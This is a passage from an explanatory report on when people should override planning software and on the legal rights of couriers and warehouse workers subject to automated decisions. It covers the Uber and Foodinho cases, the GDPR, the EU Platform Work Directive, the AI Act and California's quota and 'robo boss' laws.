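| Three manufacturers, raised | 20.2% → 17.6% | 29.1% → 39.6% |
| Three manufacturers, lowered | 20.7% → 15.7% | 46.9% → 26.6% |
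| One retailer, raised | 21.2% → 43.2% | 32.1% → 64.9% |
| One retailer, lowered | 25.0% → 20.9% | 40.9% → 28.5% |

When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast, the median error fell, but a minority of very large mistakes increased the average error. The retailer's planners did worse. In 50.6 per cent of the cases where they raised the forecast, they should have lowered it or left it alone. After the manufacturers' planners changed a forecast in the wrong direction, a third of the changes in the next period were also wrong, which suggests that planners were not simply predicting real rises in demand for the wrong month or week.

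Percentage errors make raised forecasts look somewhat worse than they are. A forecast of 200 for a demand of 100 is off by 100 per cent, but a forecast of 100 for a demand of 200 is off by only 50 per cent. The count of changes in the wrong direction doesn't have this weakness, and it supports the same conclusion. A planner might also deliberately forecast high because a shortage would be worse than a surplus. The stock rule already has a separate term to protect against shortages, so raising the forecast as well adds that protection twice.

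The manufacturers' planners changed between 61 and 92 per cent of their forecasts, which suggests that many of the changes were not responses to special events. The data date from 2003 to 2005 and involve simple statistical forecasts. A newer system may already include promotions and weather, which would leave planners with less to add.

### Merchants and packers

When a merchant keeps a product that the software recommended removing, the retailer cannot observe what removing it would have earned. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, report an experiment that solved this problem at a car parts retailer. For each of about 4,400 products, the company followed the software in a random 15 per cent of stores and the merchants in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent.

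The overrides raised profits for products in their growth stage and lowered them for mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that a new product has little sales history for the software to learn from, while a merchant may know that a popular car is reaching the age at which a certain part fails. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, similarly reports that managers improved forecasts when data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but made them worse when colleagues pressured them or their incentives were misaligned.

 

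*Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examines packing in warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, where software tells workers which box to use and in which order to fill it. Workers overrode the instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, which slowed packing. Some saw a better solution, for instance because they knew that a soft item would fold. Others found the instructions too complicated to follow exactly, or did not want to follow them.

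Sun and colleagues wrote a new algorithm that predicts when a worker is likely to switch to a larger box and adjusts the instructions for those packages in advance, rather than forbidding the switch. In a randomised experiment, workers switched boxes for 23.8 per cent of these packages, down from 29.5 per cent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent. The company still has to weigh the time saved against any extra cardboard and van space.

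### Drivers who leave the planned route

Delivery drivers depart from their plans far more often than packers do. At a large soft-drinks company, three out of four deliveries in one year did not follow the planned sequence, according to Supply Chain Management Review's *Learning from route plan deviations in last mile delivery*. Amazon says its drivers deviate partly because they know where they can park, when traffic is bad and which stops they can conveniently serve together. Wu, Song and colleagues (2022) add that the software minimises cost, time or distance, which may not be what drivers care about.

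In 2021 Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held a competition to build this knowledge into software. Entrants had to predict the order in which experienced drivers would visit their stops. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the data, which cover 9,184 routes that Amazon drivers completed in five US metropolitan areas in 2018. The 6,112 training routes averaged 148 stops, and each is labelled low, medium or high quality.

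These data are often useful for teaching software to plan like a driver, but they can't show whether drivers were right to leave the plan. They include the order drivers followed but not the order Amazon's software proposed. The quality labels don't solve this problem, because they combine productivity with customer satisfaction and the driver's experience, and a high-quality route may have followed the plan exactly.

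*Last-mile delivery route deviations dataset* (Konovalenko and Iversen, 2024) contains both the planned and actual order of stops for a logistics company in two countries. Researchers can use it to measure how much distance drivers added or saved by departing from the plan. The effect on time is harder to judge because drivers may depart from the plan mainly on days with heavy traffic. Their routes would then look slow even if the planned order would have been slower.

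### Giving people a little control

People improve plans most when they have information the software lacks, such as a closed road or a new customer. They may also reject good advice because they have seen the software make a mistake, even when their own mistakes are larger. Researchers call this algorithm aversion.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people are more willing to use a model if they can adjust its forecasts. They asked 288 people to predict how 20 school students had ranked in a maths test, on a scale from 0 to 100. Most participants could choose between their own forecasts and those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 points on average. Of those who could not change the model's forecasts, 32 per cent chose the model, compared with 76 per cent of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points.

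A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how much participants could change the model's forecasts. Of those who could change nothing, 47 per cent chose to use the model, compared with 71 per cent of those who could change each forecast by up to 10 points. The share was the same with a limit of five points, and 68 per cent with a limit of two. Participants with some control also made more accurate forecasts, mainly because more of them used the model.

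A company should be careful about copying this limit, because the participants saw the same information that the model used and so had little to add. A stock planner who knows that a competitor's factory has burned down needs to make a large change, and Fildes and colleagues found that large changes helped most. A strict limit would block large changes and allow the small ones that often do damage. A better rule might let planners make small changes freely and ask for a reason for large ones. Neither study tested such a rule, but it would limit the harm from habitual tinkering while still letting planners use what they know.

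### Language models between the planner and the optimiser

A planner can now state a rule in ordinary words and leave the mathematics to a language model. *ARS* (2025) gives such rules to a language-model solver. One of them requires a priority customer to be among the first three stops of at least one route. This wording leaves room for misunderstanding, because visiting the customer third on a route that starts at noon would satisfy it, even if the planner wanted a delivery before nine.

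The language model can also leave a rule out of the mathematical model it writes and still produce a plan that looks sensible. *Beyond Objective Equivalence* (2026) tests for this by taking a valid plan and breaking one rule on purpose, for example by leaving out a customer or having one van collect a parcel and another deliver it. If the mathematical model accepts the broken plan, a rule is missing. A company could run the same test before it releases a plan. Checking the final routes by eye is less reliable, because a missing rule may make no difference today but cause a missed delivery next week.

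Both works study routing problems. They don't measure how well a language-model agent, which also carries out its decisions, would dispatch vans or book freight for a company. The translation errors matter more for such an agent because it can misread the planner's request and make a booking before anyone sees the mistake.

### Approval thresholds and exception queues

One safeguard is an approval threshold, a limit above which the software must wait for a person. Reviewing a plan is worth the effort if

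p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the plan contains a mistake, d is the chance that the reviewer catches it, L is the loss if nobody does, and c is the cost of the review. Suppose 2 per cent of plans contain a mistake, reviewers catch 60 per cent of these, and a review costs €1 of a planner's time. A review then pays off if a mistake would cost more than about €83. The threshold should be higher if reviewers also spoil good plans.

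Automated systems need more than a limit on the value of each order. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca recall a case in which automatic pricing set thousands of products at £0.01, and many small sellers lost up to £100,000. Each sale was for a tiny amount, so only a limit on price changes would have stopped them. In freight, an agent limited to €1,000 per booking could still book ten unnecessary loads at €900 each, so the company also needs a limit on the daily total.

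Plans that exceed a threshold, or that the software can't complete, go into an exception queue for a planner to settle. Suppose a company makes 2,000 plans a day and sends 4 per cent of them, or 80, to a planner who can review 96. On a day of heavy snow, the software might send 20 per cent, or 400, leaving 304 without review. The company has to decide in advance whether to release or hold these when the vans are due to leave. Releasing them removes the check on the day when mistakes are most likely, while holding them makes parcels late. The planner can at least prioritise the queue by deadline and possible loss.

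A log of overrides should contain the proposed plan, the change, the reason and the result. If several drivers give "road closed to vans" as their reason, the company can correct the map so that nobody has to make that override again. Drivers will give less honest reasons if they fear being disciplined for them.

### Amazon's dispute over staffing software

In July 2026, Business Insider reported on internal Amazon documents about a trial of software that decides how many people should work in each part of a warehouse. The reports describe machine-learning tools, not language-model agents. According to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, managers kept bypassing the software's recommendations, and a planning document listed enforcing them as a goal for 2026.

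El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* reports that managers complained that the software took staff away after brief drops in parcel numbers, although the work could return within minutes. They also objected that it lacked information about what individual workers could do. When one manager asked for enforcement to stop at once, a product manager agreed within minutes, according to newmoney's *Amazon*.

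These complaints describe knowledge that the software lacked, which is the best reason for an override. But IT之家 also reports that Amazon's documents mention overstaffed warehouses and managers who hid working hours by editing time records. Those overrides protected managers' own areas and gave the software no useful information. A log of honest reasons would have helped Amazon distinguish them from overrides based on knowledge the software lacked.

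Amazon rejected the premise of the report. It said it was testing the software at a small number of US sites, managers still made the final decisions and the problems were not widespread. Amazon describes its estimate of savings, hundreds of millions of dollars a year, as theoretical, so the figure is a forecast rather than a result of the trial.

Amazon could measure the software's accuracy without enforcing every decision. According to one of the documents, it could not do so without enforcement, which is partly true because an overridden recommendation is never tested. But the car-parts retailer followed its software in a random 15 per cent of stores and learned what overrides cost and for which products they paid off. Amazon could do the same with a random share of shifts, as long as managers could still stop a move that would put someone in danger.

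## Automated decisions about drivers, couriers and warehouse workers

Amazon's warehouse managers could bypass staffing software they distrusted. The workers whom such software moves between tasks usually can't.

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work, or to discipline workers. In an OECD survey cited in ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026), 90 per cent of American managers said they had at least one such tool, compared with 79 per cent in Europe and 40 per cent in Japan. The figures cover many kinds of tool, so they don't show how often software disciplines people.

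### How the software allots, times and scores work

A delivery app can collect orders for a few seconds and then match them to couriers together. Suppose courier A is two minutes from order 1 and three from order 2, while courier B is four minutes from order 1 and nine from order 2. If A took the nearer order, B would have the nine-minute trip, and their combined travel time would be 11 minutes. The software therefore sends A to order 2 and B to order 1, which takes seven minutes in total. A sees a nearer order go to someone else. The reason is B's location, which the company may have to withhold from A to protect B's privacy.

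In warehouses, a handheld scanner can log each item, and the software divides the number of items by the hours worked. A worker who picks 100 items an hour handles 750 in a 7.5-hour shift. If she spends 12 minutes walking to the toilet and back, she picks 730, and her recorded rate falls to 97.3. She appears too slow for a quota of 100 items an hour, although she kept that pace whenever she was picking.

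A performance score combines several measures. For example, a company might base half of a courier's score on punctuality and let couriers with the highest scores choose their shifts first. If slow restaurants reduce a courier's punctuality from 95 to 75 per cent, the score falls by 10 points and the courier may lose a well-paid Friday evening shift. Scores can also affect safety. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that some workers said ratings and bonuses pushed them to accept orders for unsafe work.

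### One suspension from signal to review

The software can also flag an account for suspension. Uber described one such rule to a Dutch court. The rule used the number of rides a driver had completed, the number of cancelled rides that had earned him a fee, and the ratio between the two. A high ratio of cancellation fees to completed rides can mean that a driver accepts rides only to collect the fees.

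Suppose a delivery company uses a similar rule and flags any courier whose ratio is above 0.3. One courier completes 20 jobs in a week and receives fees for 12 cancelled ones, a ratio of 0.6. The software flags the account and a reviewer suspends it. But 10 of the cancellations came from one office block, where the map sends couriers to a locked rear gate while customers wait at the front. The reviewer could have found this in the location records and messages, but looked only at the ratio.

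The courier needs a detailed notice to get the mistake corrected. "We suspended your account for fraud" gives him nothing specific to dispute. If the company lists the 12 jobs, he can point to the gate as the cause, and a second reviewer can restore his account and correct the map for everyone.

| Person | Needs to know | Can then |
|---|---|---|
| Courier | That software flagged the account, which jobs it counted, what rule he allegedly broke and whom to contact | Dispute the facts or supply missing ones |
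| Reviewer | The courier's account of events, location records, messages and how often the rule is wrong | Confirm or reject the suspension |
| Workers' representative | How many people the rule affects, where they work and how often reviewers reverse it | Find a pattern and negotiate a change to the rule |

A courier can't see that the company suspended 40 others because of the same gate, but the representative can if the company supplies totals. The representative doesn't need anyone's private messages for this.

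### Explanation and review under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, protects both employees and the self-employed. Article 15 lets people obtain a copy of their personal data. For automated decisions covered by Article 22, the company must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

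Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

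Because of the word "solely", companies can have an employee click "confirm" and argue that a human decided. The EU Court of Justice limited this argument in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that reviewers nearly always follow, although in the SCHUFA case one company produced the score and another used it.

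In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the court set out what a meaningful explanation contains. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

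The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation, so a plausible reason that the software did not use would not be enough. The company could tell the courier that the rule would not have flagged him if he had received six cancellation fees for his 20 completed jobs. This counterfactual is much easier to find than one for a neural network, because the rule is a simple ratio.

### The Uber and Ola judgments

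Drivers from Britain and one from Portugal tested these rights in an Amsterdam court against Uber and Ola, another taxi app. Uber's software had flagged several of them for fraud, and the company had deactivated their accounts. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first judgment, two employees of Uber's risk team had to agree before the company deactivated an account. The district court accepted this as human involvement. In the Ola case, it ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation.

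On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the finding on Uber's reviewers. Uber said that staff in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after the software flagged it. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court found that Uber had not shown these investigations to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. TaxiPoint, a trade news site, reports that Uber had also not made the reviewers' qualifications clear.

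According to Fountain Court Chambers, a group of barristers, the court treated the decisions as solely automated because the human review was symbolic, so the drivers' rights under Article 22 applied. The court found too little evidence that the reviewers had influenced the decisions, though it did not find that nobody had looked at the cases. A company with the same two-person procedure and records of fraud signals its reviewers had rejected might therefore have won.

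In the appeal judgments, the court treated ride allocation, price calculation, driver ratings and Ola's fraud probability scores as automated decisions, as well as deactivation. Metikoš (2023) writes in the legal commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the court granted most of the drivers' requests for information, and expects major consequences for the right to an explanation.

Not every driver who won against Uber received an explanation. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not fully complied, and ADCU, the drivers' union, puts the resulting penalty at €584,000. The court considered the information Uber gave one driver clear and sufficient for the time being. Uber had told him about the cancellation-fee rule, what it counted and why his record had triggered it.

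On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority imposed a far larger penalty, fining Uber €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts through automated systems without adequately informing them, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026). Uber strongly disagrees with the decision and has said it will appeal.

A class action challenges how Uber sets pay and allocates rides. In *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the claimant foundation, WIE International, cites a preliminary report by the consultancy Oxera to allege that 48 per cent of drivers in a Dutch dataset had come to earn less per hour, and that these drivers lost an average of €7,508 a year. The average excludes drivers who didn't lose income, so it doesn't show how drivers as a whole fared. The foundation obtained the ride data through access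 requests, which shows how individual rights can produce evidence about a whole system, though drivers who request their data may differ from those who don't.

### The Foodinho decisions

Italy's data-protection authority brought the cases itself. In 2021 it fined Foodinho, a food-delivery company owned by Glovo, €2.6 million. Foodinho scored its couriers and used the scores to decide who could book shifts first. The authority found that the company had not adequately explained the system, had not ensured that its results were accurate, and had no procedure for couriers to obtain human intervention or contest a decision.

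Sebastian Galassi, a courier for Foodinho, died after a road accident in Florence in October 2022. The company then sent him an automated message saying it had deactivated his account for breaching its terms. The authority investigated and in November 2024 fined Foodinho another €5 million. It found similar failures in explanation and human review, and found that the app had collected couriers' locations when they weren't working. A better explanation of the rule would not have prevented the message to Galassi, but a person who asked why his deliveries had stopped could have.

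### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that organise work through apps or websites. Its main rules apply to decisions that software makes or supports, so a company can't avoid them by having a person click to approve what the software recommends.

| When | What the platform must do | Article |
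|---|---|---|
| Before introducing or substantially changing a system | Inform and consult workers' representatives | 9 and 13 |
| By the first working day, and on request | Tell the worker in writing what the systems decide, their main parameters and how much each counts | 9 |
| When restricting, suspending or terminating an account | Have a human being take the decision | 10 |
| By the day such a decision takes effect | Give the worker written reasons | 11 |
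| Within two weeks of a request for review | Reply in writing, with sufficiently precise reasons | 11 |
| Within two weeks of a decision that infringed the worker's rights | Correct it, or pay compensation if correction is impossible | 11 |
| At least every two years | Evaluate the effects of individual decisions, with workers' representatives involved | 10 |

The deadlines for review and correction can conflict. If a courier requests a review ten days after a suspension, the platform has until day 24 to reply, but Article 11, read literally, requires it to correct an unlawful suspension by day 14.

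Reviewers must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing this work. The directive also prohibits platforms from using these systems to process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, to collect data while workers are off duty, or to predict whether they will join a union. Courts must be able to order platforms to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information. Fines for breaching the data rules can reach the GDPR's upper limit of €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

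The directive gives some workers fewer rights. Article 11 excludes "business users" as an earlier EU regulation defines them, which may cover self-employed drivers who offer rides to consumers. Business users keep the right to a human decision under Article 10, but would have to rely on the earlier regulation to get reasons for a decision or complain about it. Representatives of self-employed workers can use some of the information rights only to protect personal data. The directive generally doesn't cover ordinary warehouse employees, because their employers don't organise the work through a platform.

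Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), which cites EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had complied with parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status. In late November, Human Rights Watch counted eight states, including Germany, that had not published a draft.

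A courier in a country that missed the deadline generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, though national courts must interpret existing law in line with it where they can. The European Commission can take late states to the EU Court of Justice, which in 2025 fined Germany €34 million for adopting a directive on whistle-blowers late. Couriers in late states depend mainly on the GDPR until national laws exist.

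### Worker management under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act could help warehouse employees more. Annex III classifies AI as high-risk if a company uses it to decide on the terms, promotion or termination of work, to monitor and evaluate workers, or to allocate tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. The last category covers software that gives the best shifts to couriers with high ratings, but probably not software that sends the nearest courier.

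Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it, and Article 26 requires the employer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, inform workers and their representatives before using it in the workplace, and tell people when it makes or helps to make decisions about them.

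Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must significantly affect them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right can apply even when a manager made the final decision, but not where other EU law already provides it. It also depends on the system being classified as high-risk, and the high-risk duties for these systems take effect on 2 December 2027, so workers are unlikely to benefit before then.

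### Warehouse quotas and dismissals in the United States

Some American states have regulated the pace of warehouse work more directly. California's Labor Code bars quotas that prevent workers from taking meal or rest breaks, using or walking to the toilet, or following safety laws. The California Legislature notes in a bill analysis that employers may not punish anyone for missing a quota that breaks these rules. This protection is more useful to the worker whose rate fell to 97.3 than an explanation of how the software calculated that rate. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have similar laws.

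Employers in California must describe each quota in writing, and workers can ask for their own speed data. In June 2024 the state's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon replied that it had no fixed quotas and appealed. If software compares workers with each other, the pace needed to avoid discipline may change every day. This makes it harder for the company to state the pace in advance and more important for workers to know it.

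California's "No Robo Bosses Act", enacted in September 2026, prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss employees, starting on 1 July 2027 (text in CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a human must corroborate the decision. The employer must drop the system's output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it misleading. The employer must also give the employee a written notice with a contact person, and the employee can request a description of the data used.

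The corroboration requirement is weak because the reviewer may use the same data that produced the output. If the map pin is wrong, the location record will appear to support the fraud flag. According to the California Legislature, an earlier draft required an independent investigation and covered account deactivations. The final act covers only employees, so it excludes many app-based couriers.

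Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. He objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for even harmless tools, and feared that limits on using customer ratings could stop companies from rewarding good workers (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). These are reasonable objections to notices about every scheduling program, but they don't justify removing the independent investigation, which would apply only when someone faced discipline or dismissal.

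Enforcement also differs greatly from that in Europe. The act's civil penalty is $500 per violation, so 1,000 unlawful dismissals would cost an employer $500,000, apart from other remedies a court might order. Employees can't sue under the act themselves and depend on the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor to enforce it. But once they show that an employer used a system to make the decision, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

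### Fraud prevention and trade secrets

Companies argue that they must act fast against fraud and that explanations help fraudsters. If couriers learn that the threshold is 0.3, dishonest ones can stay just below it. One counterfactual explanation gives some information about the threshold, and couriers who compared their explanations could soon work it out.

This is a good reason to withhold exact thresholds in some cases, but not to withhold the facts about the person. Uber told the driver with the cancellation fees which factors it had used and why his record stood out, and the court was satisfied. He could dispute the count or explain the cancellations without seeing any program code.

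According to Eurofound, an EU agency, the 2023 appeal judgment held that trade secrets can't justify withholding information relevant to an explanation. That summary is probably too broad, since a court can reject a complete refusal and still allow a company to leave out some details. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU Court of Justice required companies that claim secrecy to give the disputed information to a court or data-protection authority, which then weighs the interests case by case to decide what the company must disclose.

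Speed is the stronger argument, because someone who has taken over a courier's account can steal parcels within hours, and under the directive a platform will need a person on duty to suspend it. The cancellation fees are less urgent. The company could let the courier keep working and hold back the 12 disputed payments while a reviewer checks them, although refusing to pay for work also requires written reasons.

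### Testing whether a review is genuine

The Amsterdam judgment and the directive suggest checking, for any review, whether the reviewer could change the decision, had time, saw evidence beyond the software's output, and knew how to judge it, and whether the company's record shows that reviews change outcomes.

A reviewer's authority depends on more than a job description. Reviewers who must justify every reversal to a manager, but never a confirmation, will learn to confirm decisions even if they have an "override" button. The directive's protection from dismissal helps only if reviewers believe that reversals won't count against them.

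The time needed for human review can be calculated. Suppose a company has 10,000 couriers, of whom 100 commit fraud in a given month. Its software flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 9,900, or 198 people. Checking location records, reading messages and calling the courier takes perhaps 20 minutes, so reviewing all 288 flags takes 96 hours. If the company allows only five hours, reviewers have about a minute for each case.

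The evidence should include the courier's account and something that doesn't depend on the data behind the flag. A reviewer who only recalculates the ratio will get 0.6 again. A competent reviewer knows how the rule works and what can produce a false flag, such as a weak satellite signal between tall buildings. Reviewers also need to know that in this example fewer than a third of flagged couriers have committed fraud.

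Reviewers who judge the cases correctly will reject 198 of the 288 flags, or 69 per cent. If a company's reviewers reject 2 per cent, either its software is much more accurate than in the example or the review is symbolic. A separate team can find out which by investigating a random sample of confirmed suspensions without seeing the first reviewer's conclusion. The sample should also include some rejected flags, because a high rejection rate doesn't prove that the review is good. Reviewers may be letting fraudsters go.
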